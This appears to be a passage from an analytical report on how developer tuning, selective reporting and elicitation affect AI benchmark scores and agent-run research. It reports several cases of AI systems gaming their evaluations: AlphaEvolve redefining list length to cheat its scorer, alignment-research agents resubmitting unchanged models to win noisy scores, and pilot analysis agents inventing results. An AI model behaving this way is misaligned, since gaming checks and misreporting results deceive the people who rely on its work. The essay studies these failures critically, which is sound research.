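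| Edited with the Insights Generator report | 57.4% (± 1.5) | 20.5% (± 0.6) |
| Gap between the two groups | 14.2 points (p = .016) | 2.1 points (p = .053) |

The figures after ± are standard errors across engineers. On the spreadsheet tasks, 90 minutes of work with the better report roughly doubled the score. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups is 3.6 to 24.8 points, so the better report probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

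On APEX-Agents, sixteen engineers each spent two hours editing the scaffold and barely improved the score. The better group gained one percentage point, or about one and a half tasks out of 144. In another part of the study, five runs of the unmodified scaffold on the same tasks averaged 21.4%, higher than either group's score.

The difference between the benchmarks probably reflects what was wrong with each scaffold. In a related experiment on the spreadsheet tasks, Insights Generator traced 84% of the first round's failures to the agent writing formulas with a tool that stored them as text and never calculated them. An engineer who knows about such a fault can fix it in minutes. Failures on APEX-Agents included poor planning over long tasks and running out of room for tool output, which are harder to fix with a prompt. Testing a change on the development tasks could also take ten minutes,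 so the engineers had time for only a few attempts.

The engineers never saw the test tasks, so the spreadsheet gain can't come from fitting the scaffold to those tasks individually. Some of it could still come from fitting the scaffold to the benchmark's format and grader, which were the same for the development and test tasks.

The comparison with the unmodified scaffold is less reliable than the comparison between the groups. The engineers' briefing gave a baseline of 44% on the development tasks, and Manglik and colleagues don't reconcile this with the 27.0% on the test tasks. A change of model may explain the difference, because the results table describes a GPT-5.2 scaffold, whereas the protocol specifies Claude Opus 4.6 for the edited ones. If the true baseline was near 44%, the simpler report produced no gain and the better one produced a gain of about 13 points. The experiment also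 had no group without a report, so it can't show how much the engineers would have achieved without one.

Manglik and colleagues separated the variation in scores between engineers given the same report from the variation between runs of the same scaffold. The standard deviation was about 7.3 points between engineers and 3.0 between runs. Two competent people with the same instructions, tools and time would therefore produce scaffolds whose scores differed by about 8 points on average. When a paper reports one tuned scaffold, its score partly reflects who tuned it.

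### When software does the editing

Manglik and colleagues also replaced the engineers with a coding agent that edited the scaffold over several rounds. On the spreadsheet tasks, one version of this agent saw only the scaffold's code, with no report or failure records. Its first round of edits still raised the held-out score from 41% to 80%. Much of the available gain therefore came from fixing faults that a reader could find or guess from the code.

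In the second round, the same agent told the model to write its best estimate whenever it was unsure of a value. Some cells were supposed to be left blank, and the score fell to 58%.

On APEX-Agents, the result depended on whether the researchers reported the round with the best score on a separate set of validation tasks or the one with the best score on the test itself. The table gives the number of test tasks solved, out of 144.

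| What the coding agent received | Rounds | Round chosen on validation tasks | Best round on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator report | 7 | 28 | 42 |
| Report from Claude Code agents | 4 | 23 | 32 |
| Report from a recursive language model | 4 | 30 | 32 |
| Records of failures, no report | 2 | 39 | 39 |
| Scaffold code only | 3 | 35 | 35 |
| Unmodified scaffold, average of five runs | – | 30.8 | 30.8 |

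The paper's main text reports the right-hand scores, labelled as upper bounds, and Insights Generator leads on those. On the validation-chosen scores, it does worse than both the unmodified scaffold and giving the agent no report. Insights Generator also had seven rounds to produce a high score, while the others had between two and four. If all seven versions had been exactly as good as the unmodified scaffold, picking the best test score could still have produced an average gain of up to 6.6 tasks, more than half of the apparent gain of 11. Manglik and colleagues explain that they used the best test round because validation scores barely predicted test scores on this benchmark (a correlation of 0.25). But a weak validation set is a reason to doubt every column of the table, and the right-hand scores were still chosen for being the highest.

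Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, found a similar problem when models built their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Each model wrote a scaffold, used it to play five development games and revised the whole program twice. Across 27 such series, performance ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and gains on the development games overstated the improvement on held-out ones. Even a scaffold that already played well could get worse at the next revision. A human developer might judge better which changes will generalise, but also edits in response to failures on a handful of games.

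### Gemini Plays Pokémon

Another way to separate an agent's ability from its developer's help is to finish the scaffold, freeze it and run the agent again. In 2025, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google did this with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played the long role-playing game Pokémon Blue on a public video stream. His notes, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describe two runs.

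The first run was openly a development run, in which the engineer changed the scaffold as difficulties arose. The agent finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours. He writes that his interventions improved the agent's general reasoning and gave no specific hints, except for telling the model to talk to a certain character twice to obtain a key, which he attributes to a bug in the game.

The second run began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. Google describes it as fully autonomous, with a "finalized fixed agentic harness". The engineer's notes are largely consistent with this. He promised to leave the prompts and tools alone and to intervene only if a limitation of the system left the agent completely stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and start again from the beginning. He had first started the run on 17 May, but restarted it on 22 May so that viewers could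 watch it alongside a relaunched project in which Claude played the sister game, Pokémon Red. He made "minor harness improvements" at the restart, so the scaffold was fixed only from 22 May.

Starting again after a fix is a good rule because it ensures that no completed run contains a mid-game rescue. But the result still isn't a success rate, because attempts that get stuck are treated as development and only the one that finishes is reported.

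The scaffold was fixed during the second run, but several things had changed since the first:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Changed during play | Complete from the start |
| Help during play | Occasional | None planned, short of a restart |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental 03-25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 |
| Prompt | Revised along the way | Told the model to play as a newcomer |

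The halved time could come from the newer model, from having every tool available from the start, or from luck, since there was only one run of each kind. Much of the human help was now inside the scaffold, so the shorter time doesn't show that the agent needed no help.

Two of the agent's tools were separate copies of Gemini with their own prompts. One planned routes through the game's mazes, and the other was for puzzles in which the player pushes boulders into place. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, a commentary on Google's report, observes that the boulder tool exists for just one kind of puzzle in the game. The scaffold also read the player's position and other facts directly from the game's memory and passed them to the model as text, because Gemini struggled to read the screen. When the engineer removed the screen images for part of the game, the agent played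 about as well as before.

The instruction to play as a newcomer was also a response to a failure seen in this game. Gemini had at times spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a thirsty guard. The tea exists only in later remakes, and in Pokémon Blue the guard wants a drink from a vending machine. Telling the model to disregard what it already knew about the game partly solved the problem. A reader of the prompt would take the instruction for general advice, because it mentions neither tea nor guards.

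After 813 hours, the engineer knew where the agent got lost and what information it lacked. Freezing the scaffold stopped him from adding more, but throughout the second run the agent could still use whatever he had already added based on that knowledge. Pokémon Blue was a development task in both runs, in the terms used for LangChain's coding agent. A held-out test would have run the frozen scaffold on a comparable game that the engineer had not used during development.

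This is not a criticism of the engineer, who asked people not to treat the project as a benchmark and warned against comparing Gemini with Claude, because the two had different tools and information. Google's report, however, presents the runs as evidence of the model's long-term planning and reasoning. The runs are evidence of that, since a weak model couldn't finish the game with any scaffold of this kind. But they can't show how much of the planning the model would have managed in a game nobody had prepared it for.

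### ARC-AGI-3 and scaffolds made for the test

ARC-AGI-3 was designed to keep this kind of knowledge out of its scores. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person. If a person needs 10 actions to complete a level and an agent takes 100, the agent earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The benchmark includes only games that at least two people in a test group of ten solved at first sight.

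*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the benchmark, distinguishes two ways that a developer's knowledge can inflate a score. In task-specific overfitting, a developer who has seen the public games builds a scaffold and tests it on those same games. To demonstrate the danger, the foundation released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. In domain-specific overfitting, the scaffold contains strategies for this type of game in general. Testing on hidden games protects against the first problem but not the second, because those strategies work on the hidden games too.

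The foundation at first allowed no scaffold on its official leaderboard except a short prompt that was the same for every model, and it gave the models no tools. It wanted the benchmark to measure the general intelligence of AI systems, not the human intelligence that went into a scaffold. Developers could publish scores from their own scaffolds on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation did not normally verify. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best official score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

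The foundation supported the rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. A scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87. On another, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold.

The paper concludes that success on games the developers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. Its results on TR87 and BP35 support only the narrower claim that success does not always carry over. The researchers had seen neither game, and the scaffold carried over almost perfectly to TR87 but not at all to BP35. A developer who tested only one of them would have concluded that the scaffold either worked in general or was useless, depending on the game. An average over many unseen games would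 be more informative than either result.

The TR87 result also raised a problem for the foundation's own rule. As the paper acknowledges, Opus 4.6 could evidently perceive the game and play it well with a suitable scaffold. The official score of zero for that game accurately recorded what the model did with the common prompt, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do.

### Two settings and a threefold gain

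In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of only 7.8% to two features of the official software. The score had surprised the company because the same model had finished a Pokémon game, and staff read through its attempts to find the causes. After every action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The software also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters.

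OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between turns and summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

The staff tuned these settings by hand, but had little room to fit them to the games. Both settings were already standard in the company's products, ChatGPT and Codex, and neither contains any information about puzzles. Selection inflates a score least when people choose from a short list of general options, as the staff did here.

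François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, took a similar position. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were not developed for the benchmark and that every customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if the settings and cost were clear.

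The foundation has since changed its rules. Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize may test models in two scaffolds and reports the results separately. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed, such as the two that OpenAI had switched on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how far apart the two can be on games that are not public:

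| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the Standard and Provider Adapter scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort, far more than Epoch AI found by switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Neither scaffold contains advice on how to play, so knowledge of the games can't explain the difference. The runs with the Provider Adapter were also cheaper. The model mainly needed to remember its earlier reasoning, but a reader who saw only the Standard scores would think it needed a lot of reasoning to play at all.

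The foundation keeps the Standard scaffold because it believes that a truly general AI should succeed even under those conditions, and because a shared interface makes comparisons fair. These reasons are sensible, but the boundary between a model and its scaffold changes over time, as *ARC-AGI-3* itself points out. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps before it answers, began as something outsiders added to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. A rule that excludes scaffolds may therefore exclude techniques that soon become an ordinary part of models.

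### The case for tuning harder

For most benchmarks, the worry is that tuning makes a score too high, but tests for dangerous capabilities risk scores that are too low. They are meant to show whether a model could, for example, carry out a serious cyberattack, so that its developer can decide what safeguards it needs. Evaluators therefore practise elicitation, which means they deliberately work on the prompts, tools and scaffold to find the most a model can do. If they do too little of this work, they under-elicit the model.

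The argument for elicitation has four premises:

1. The people who might misuse a model will adapt the scaffold to their purpose, and may have months to do it.
2. A low score in one scaffold shows what the model did there and doesn't show that it lacks the ability.
3. Fairly small changes to a scaffold can raise a score a great deal.
4. Underestimating a dangerous ability costs more than overestimating it, because a developer can relax a safeguard more easily than undo the harm from a model released without one.

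If all four premises hold, evaluators should tune at least as hard as a capable misuser would. The third premise is empirical, and OpenAI's two settings, the Duke scaffold's success on TR87 and the spreadsheet experiment all support it. APEX-Agents is a counterexample, at least for two hours of work per engineer. Because nobody can tell in advance which kind of task a dangerous capability will resemble, evaluators have a reason to try tuning.

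The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Overestimates also have drawbacks, such as delaying useful products or making people discount later warnings. The premise is strongest where the possible harm is very large or where the developer will publish the model's weights, since published weights can't be recalled.

The earlier breakdown of a score into luck, fit and real improvement needs one more term here. Let M be the highest average that the model could reach on new tasks in any scaffold that a determined user might build. As before, R is the reported score, T is the average over many runs on the same tasks, and N is the average on new tasks. Then

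R − M = (R − T) + (T − N) − (M − N)

The last term, M − N, is the elicitation gap, the ability that the evaluators' scaffold failed to bring out. Tuning can shrink this gap, but it can also increase luck and fit. A reported score can therefore be inflated and still be too low as an estimate of risk. Suppose a tuned agent reports 45%, of which 5 points are luck and fit, while a better scaffold would let the same model reach 60%. An auditor who reran the agent on new tasks would get 40% and might conclude that the report had exaggerated the danger, even though the reported score was 15 points below what the model could reach.

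Evaluators can reduce both errors by tuning the scaffold extensively on development tasks and then scoring it on held-out tasks, as Manglik and colleagues did with their engineers.

### Stopping too early

A developer can also bias a dangerous-capability test downwards without reporting anything false. Suppose the spreadsheet tasks tested a dangerous skill, and a company had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50%. A team that ran the unmodified scaffold would have reported about 41% and released the model without those safeguards. One round of automatic editing raised the same model's score to 80%, but the team would have had no obvious reason to edit the scaffold, because the first score was already below the threshold.

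Optional stopping happens in reverse when a developer who wants a low score stops editing the scaffold as soon as the score is low enough. The decision to stop biases the result, even if the final scaffold and score are genuine.

Evaluators can under-elicit a model without any motive to do so. The foundation had no interest in making GPT-5.6 Sol look weak, and it chose a plain interface to be fair. OpenAI says this was not the first time a public benchmark had produced surprisingly low scores because the testers' software dropped a model's reasoning. The developer's staff know how a model works best, but an outside evaluator may not.

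Independent testers may find it harder to elicit a model's best performance. *Gemini 2.5* says that a group outside the model's development team runs the tests that inform Google's release decisions, on datasets that the developers don't have. This protects the results from fitting to the test data and from developers who would prefer a low score. But the testers need to learn from the developers which settings, tools and prompts suit the model, or their unfamiliarity with it may lower its score.

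A low score is more convincing if the evaluators report how many hours they spent, how many versions they built, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Even then, it does not show that the model could do no better. On APEX-Agents, sixteen engineers spent up to 32 hours in all without improving on the unmodified scaffold. In the automated experiment, however, an agent that read the raw records of failures reached 39 of 144 tasks (27%) after two rounds. That was a single trial and may be partly due to luck, but it is enough to make the engineers' lack of improvement a weak basis for ruling out an ability.

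### When people quote the tuned score

The main objection to elicitation is that a team tunes a scaffold to find the most a model can do, and others then quote the score as the model's ordinary performance. This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, when The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's figure came from public games and from settings its staff had chosen after studying the model's failures, whereas the official scores came from the foundation's standardised testing. The comparison may still have been fairer than the official one, since part of the dispute was whether OpenAI's model had lacked features in the official software that Anthropic's already had. But neither comparison shows which model is better when both have equal help.

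The usual reply is to publish two clearly labeled scores, one from a standard scaffold and one from the best scaffold the testers could build. The foundation now does this for ARC-AGI-3, and Epoch AI's two kinds of test have the same purpose. This works for people who read the labels, but less well for headlines, which have room for one number and tend to use the higher one. Still, the objection is about how people use a score, and it gives no reason to think that an untuned score would better estimate what a model could do if someone misused it.

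A harder objection is that elicitation has no natural end. The scaffold that replays human moves scores 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, but that score clearly doesn't reflect the model's own ability. Evaluators need some limit, and a reasonable one is to allow help such as expert advice on method but exclude anything a user could provide only by already having the solution, such as an answer key.

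This limit is rightly looser than Chollet's. He excludes custom-made scaffolds because his benchmark for general intelligence is meant to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for. A test of whether a model is safe to release may need those same scaffolds, because a criminal trying to break into a bank's computers will build whatever works.

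## Human choices in research done by agents

When an agent does research, people choose the question, what counts as a good answer and which findings to publish, as well as the agent's scaffold. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a coding agent once ran experiments for more than 20 hours without human intervention. Even in this set-up, the researcher supplies the question, a plan and a list of approaches that have already failed, adjusts the priorities after reading the agent's reports, and decides which results are worth publishing.

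### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers given the same data and the same question can reach different answers. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams analysed whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 of the 29 found significant evidence of bias. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used AI agents in place of human teams, which let them repeat an analysis thousands of times and vary one condition at a time.

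They used the referee data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys going back to 1948. For each dataset they fixed a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. In the surveys, for example, the agents were asked to test whether people who watch more television news show a closer link between their ideology and their policy positions. Each agent then cleaned the data, chose the control variables and the statistical model, ran its own code, and reported an estimate, a p-value and a verdict on whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. The agents ran on four models, two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

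Bertran and colleagues also gave the agents one of five personas by changing the prompt. A separate AI auditor reviewed every run and rejected those with invalid methods.

| Persona | Instruction | Runs rejected by the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | No expectation either way | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the data to support the hypothesis, but follow sound practice | 22% |
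| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the most supportive defensible analysis and present it as the main result | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, by whatever means, without mentioning it in the report | 57% |

Runs on the same data often led to opposite conclusions. In the election surveys, estimates ranged from negative to positive even among runs that passed the audit. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to ordinary choices, such as how many control variables to include, how to calculate standard errors and how to combine election years.

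The persona shifted the verdicts in a consistent direction. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was higher with the strong confirmation-seeking persona than with the negative one, by 34 percentage points in the election surveys and 66 in the programming trial. Most of the shift came from telling the agents to search for support. The negative and positive personas, which differed only in what they expected to find, gave fairly similar results. In earlier studies, human analysts' prior beliefs were also only weakly related to their conclusions.

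The 66-point gap therefore shows how far deliberate steering can move an agent's conclusion. The long confirmation-seeking prompt explicitly instructs the agent to use one-sided tests, avoid held-out data and prefer whichever assumptions strengthen the result. A user who only mentions that she expects an effect will probably move the conclusion much less.

### Why auditing left a spread

The auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. It checked whether the agent had estimated the right quantity, used suitable methods and reported numbers it had computed. These checks were necessary because some agents in pilot runs had invented results, and others had recalled the published findings on referees instead of analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%).

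Auditing narrowed the gap between personas, mainly by removing more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs. It could not close the gap because the same question can have several valid analyses. A careful reviewer might accept a regression with four control variables and another with ten, even if only one of them supports the hypothesis. An agent with a confirmation-seeking persona can choose the one that does, and each of its choices will look reasonable.

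The auditor also judged each run separately. It could detect an agent trying many analyses within a transcript, but not a person launching many agents and keeping one report. If 30% of neutral, valid runs support a hypothesis, a researcher who launches five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one supportive report, and that report would pass the audit because the run that produced it was valid.

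Fixing the choices beforehand reduces the spread more. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one. The test covered one method on one dataset, and a vaguer description would presumably have left more room for disagreement.

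### When a subset looks like a robustness check

Bertran and colleagues held the data fixed and let the analysis vary. In experiments on how language models behave, researchers also generate the data, so they have more choices to make. Vaccaro's simulation tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. For example, people who have just considered whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres tend to give a higher estimate of its length than people who considered 500 kilometres.

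Vaccaro tested 2,430 specifications, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if estimates move towards the anchor and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could pick specifications that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

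The researcher could even present the selected results as evidence that the effect is general. Anchoring in three models from different families is good evidence of this only if the researcher chose the models before seeing their results, since a fluke in one would then be unlikely to recur in the other two. Suppose each of nine models has an even chance of showing a positive effect, independently of the others. Three models chosen in advance will all show it 12.5% of the time, but a researcher who tests all nine will find at least three positive ones 91% of the time. If the nine models come from three families of three, she will find at least one positive model in every family 67% of the time.

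Not all the variation in the simulation is arbitrary. Some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others, and an anchor may have a stronger effect when the question explicitly mentions it than when it appears in passing. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring in general.

### A mathematician's successive runs

People also steer research while the search for a result is still under way. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* with AlphaEvolve, which their employer, Google DeepMind, built to search for mathematical constructions. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and a scoring program. Language models then repeatedly rewrite the starting program, building on versions that score well, but they cannot edit the scoring program.

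Eleven outside mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed them and examined the logs. One participant, working on a matrix problem, began with a series of short runs, each with a slightly different set-up, and only later moved to runs lasting several days. In the interviews, the mathematicians explained what they learn at each stage.

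At the start, people often learn that they haven't fully specified the problem. Many participants typed a brief description, let an assistant draft the programs, ran a quick test and corrected whatever looked wrong. One avoided thinking too long beforehand because correcting the assistant's guess was easier.

During a long run, the researchers check progress every day or every few days. Few read the programs, which can exceed a thousand lines. They look at the score curve and at pictures of the constructions to see whether the search is making real progress or just gaining tiny amounts through chance and rounding. Some know which value would be interesting and stop a run that seems unlikely to reach it.

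A rapidly rising score can mean that the system has found a way to cheat. In one run, the system created a new kind of list and redefined "length" for it. When the system cheats, the user has to repair the scoring program and start again. An assistant that checks for common loopholes before a run caught some of these problems, but others appeared only during the search.

A score that stops rising may mean the scoring program gives too little guidance. One participant was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (flat surfaces that divide a high-dimensional space) that together met a geometric condition. AlphaEvolve easily found a solution with n hyperplanes, or n − 1 with a hint from the participant. After that, the score did not show whether a failed attempt was close to succeeding. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit to smaller sets that covered almost all the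 points. The participant proposed counting how many edges the hyperplanes sliced, but warned that a 99% solution can look very different from a complete one. The team member suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still favoring complete ones.

When a result looks promising, participants check it for errors and sometimes let the run continue in case a simpler version appears. They also try to work out whether the system found a new strategy or a lucky configuration. A new strategy may become the starting point for another problem.

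### Closing a loophole or supplying an idea

All of these changes are manual tuning, because the mathematician makes them after seeing results. But they differ in how much the mathematician contributes to the eventual discovery. A useful way to judge that contribution is to ask what someone would need to know to make the change.

| Change | Knowledge it requires | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
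| Reject lists that misreport their length | What counts as a valid answer | Excludes false answers without favouring any true one |
| Give partial credit for near misses | Which incomplete answers are likely to lead to complete ones | Directs the search to a region that the person finds promising |
| Start from a known construction or add a hint | Part of a solution | Supplies some of the mathematics |

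Closing a loophole amounts to correcting a faulty grader, and someone who knows only the definition of the problem can do it. Partial credit is harder to classify because, although it doesn't contain a solution, choosing a good measure of closeness to one can take insight, as the participant's warning about 99% solutions shows.

The system already contains some human knowledge before the mathematician starts. In work on kissing numbers, which concern how many equal spheres can touch a central one, experts at Google DeepMind found that AlphaEvolve did better when it improved a search procedure and its starting points together than when it produced an arrangement of spheres directly. They built this and similar lessons into the assistant that sets up new experiments. This advice comes from studying earlier runs, though it contains no solution to any new problem.

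Restarts don't make a checkable construction less correct, but they make it harder to tell how often the system could repeat the result. Participants published several papers, but dividing their number by the 2,300 experiments would not give a meaningful success rate, because many experiments were brief trials of the same problem. Participants also had no strict limits on computing, so mathematicians with smaller budgets would probably restart less often. Some participants struggled to remember how their own experiments differed, which would make it hard to work out which change led to a discovery.

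### Choosing papers for peer review

Selection matters more when the output is a research paper, since readers can't check a paper's quality as easily as a construction's. The AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic partners, proposes ideas in machine learning, runs experiments and writes papers about them. In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI, but not which ones.

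One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand, so the organisers never made a final decision. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team looked through the generated papers and submitted what it considered the top three, taking quality and diversity into account. Lu, Lu and colleagues add in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Nature, 2026) that people kept the most promising outputs at each stage, not just at the end. They list three criteria for the final choice: the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right.

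Humans chose which papers to submit but did not edit them. The developers' technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), fairly describes the papers as "fully autonomous manuscripts" in the sense that nobody edited them, and Sakana AI later called them "unedited", but these descriptions leave out the selection. Checking the code was a substantial part of that selection, because Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementation among the system's common failures. An expert who screens out papers with this fault prevents reviewers from seeing it.

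Neither Sakana AI's announcement nor Lu and colleagues' account of the experiment includes the number of papers the system generated. Lu and colleagues refer readers to the supplementary material for details of the filtering. Without the total, one success in three submissions is compatible with very different success rates. If the system wrote ten papers and the team picked three at random, one in three would be a fair but very rough estimate. If the team picked the best three of ten and the rest would all have failed, the rate is one in ten. With 50 papers and the same assumptions, it is one in 50. Counting ideas that people dropped before the system wrote them up would lower the rate further.

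Three submissions would be too few to establish a rate even without selection. The exact 95% confidence interval for one success out of three is about 1% to 91%. The workshop also accepted 70% of its submissions, so the bar was fairly low. A system whose papers each had a 30% chance of acceptance would get at least one of three accepted about two-thirds of the time.

Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at greater cost. This is a good defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper, but it doesn't show that the system could have recognised which paper to submit. Its Automated Reviewer was about as accurate as human reviewers when accepted and rejected papers counted equally. But it would have accepted roughly half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, whereas human reviewers in an earlier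 experiment at another conference made that error 17% of the time.

### Automated alignment researchers

People can instead make most of their choices before the agents start and leave the rest to fixed rules. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took roughly this approach at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training the model for about half an hour at a time, and sharing their scores and code.

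People made several decisions that shaped the results:

- They selected the ten behaviours and, for each one, the suitable model with the most room to improve.
- They chose the benchmarks, after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each by hand.
- They wrote the agents' instructions, set the computing budget and banned the use of benchmark data or training material from stronger models.
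- They defined the score and the minimum standards for general ability.

A method's score depended on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 40%. This discouraged agents from improving on just one benchmark. Minimum standards could matter even more. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but a rule against refusing harmless requests excluded it. The best method that passed all the rules scored 21.6.

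Chen and colleagues document no human edits to the agents' methods during the runs. Between runs, they changed the conditions for planned comparisons. For example, they launched 30 runs in which the agents began with an idea from an experienced human researcher, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, but the agents in both groups had read a survey of published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless. In another comparison, they removed the shared forum, internet access or the literature survey, but they ran each version only once and treat the differences as suggestive.

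They chose and tested the methods with three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who could use it to choose methods |
|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks | The agents, who saw scores but no test examples |
| One held-out benchmark | The researchers, who used it to choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model | Nobody |

Chen and colleagues address the second row by treating Petri as the final test, because the held-out benchmark became a validation set once they had used it to choose a method. They also report that, for all ten behaviours, the method ranked first by the agents' own score before this choice beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

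The comparison with people is less reliable. Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' best score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. There were typically only four human ideas per behaviour. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above the average, and the best of four about 1.0.

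Some agents tried to exploit this noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission of this kind.

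The agents could also fit their methods to a benchmark without seeing any of its questions. Chen and colleagues let a team of agents optimise for a single benchmark of prompt injection, which means hidden instructions in the material that a model reads. The agents received only the benchmark's name, a short description and their scores. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two related benchmarks that the team had not used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The winning methods of three more teams, each optimising for a different jailbreak benchmark, also brought almost no average gain on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

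Even with several benchmarks, a higher rank did not always mean a safer model. Petri rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models may have a limit on how safe they can become, or that the benchmarks stop predicting audit scores beyond a certain point. The same pattern could also appear if the top-ranked methods ranked high partly by luck.

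In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. The agent was optimising its results on Petri, so the 65% is the best score on the same test used for selection. Unlike the experiments on small models, this one had no independent check.

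## Disclosing what people did

Readers can discount the best score of Anthropic's automated researchers because Chen and colleagues report that it is the highest of roughly 150. They can't do the same for The AI Scientist-v2's successful paper without knowing how many papers the system wrote. To judge a result from a pipeline that people have adjusted, a reader needs to know:

- every adjustment, including those the team later undid
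- when each one happened, and in particular whether it came before or after the first test score
- what the person making it had seen by then, such as scores, failed attempts or answers
- what changed in the pipeline, and what happened to the score afterwards
- how many runs and variants the team tried, including crashed and abandoned ones
- how the team chose the runs it reported

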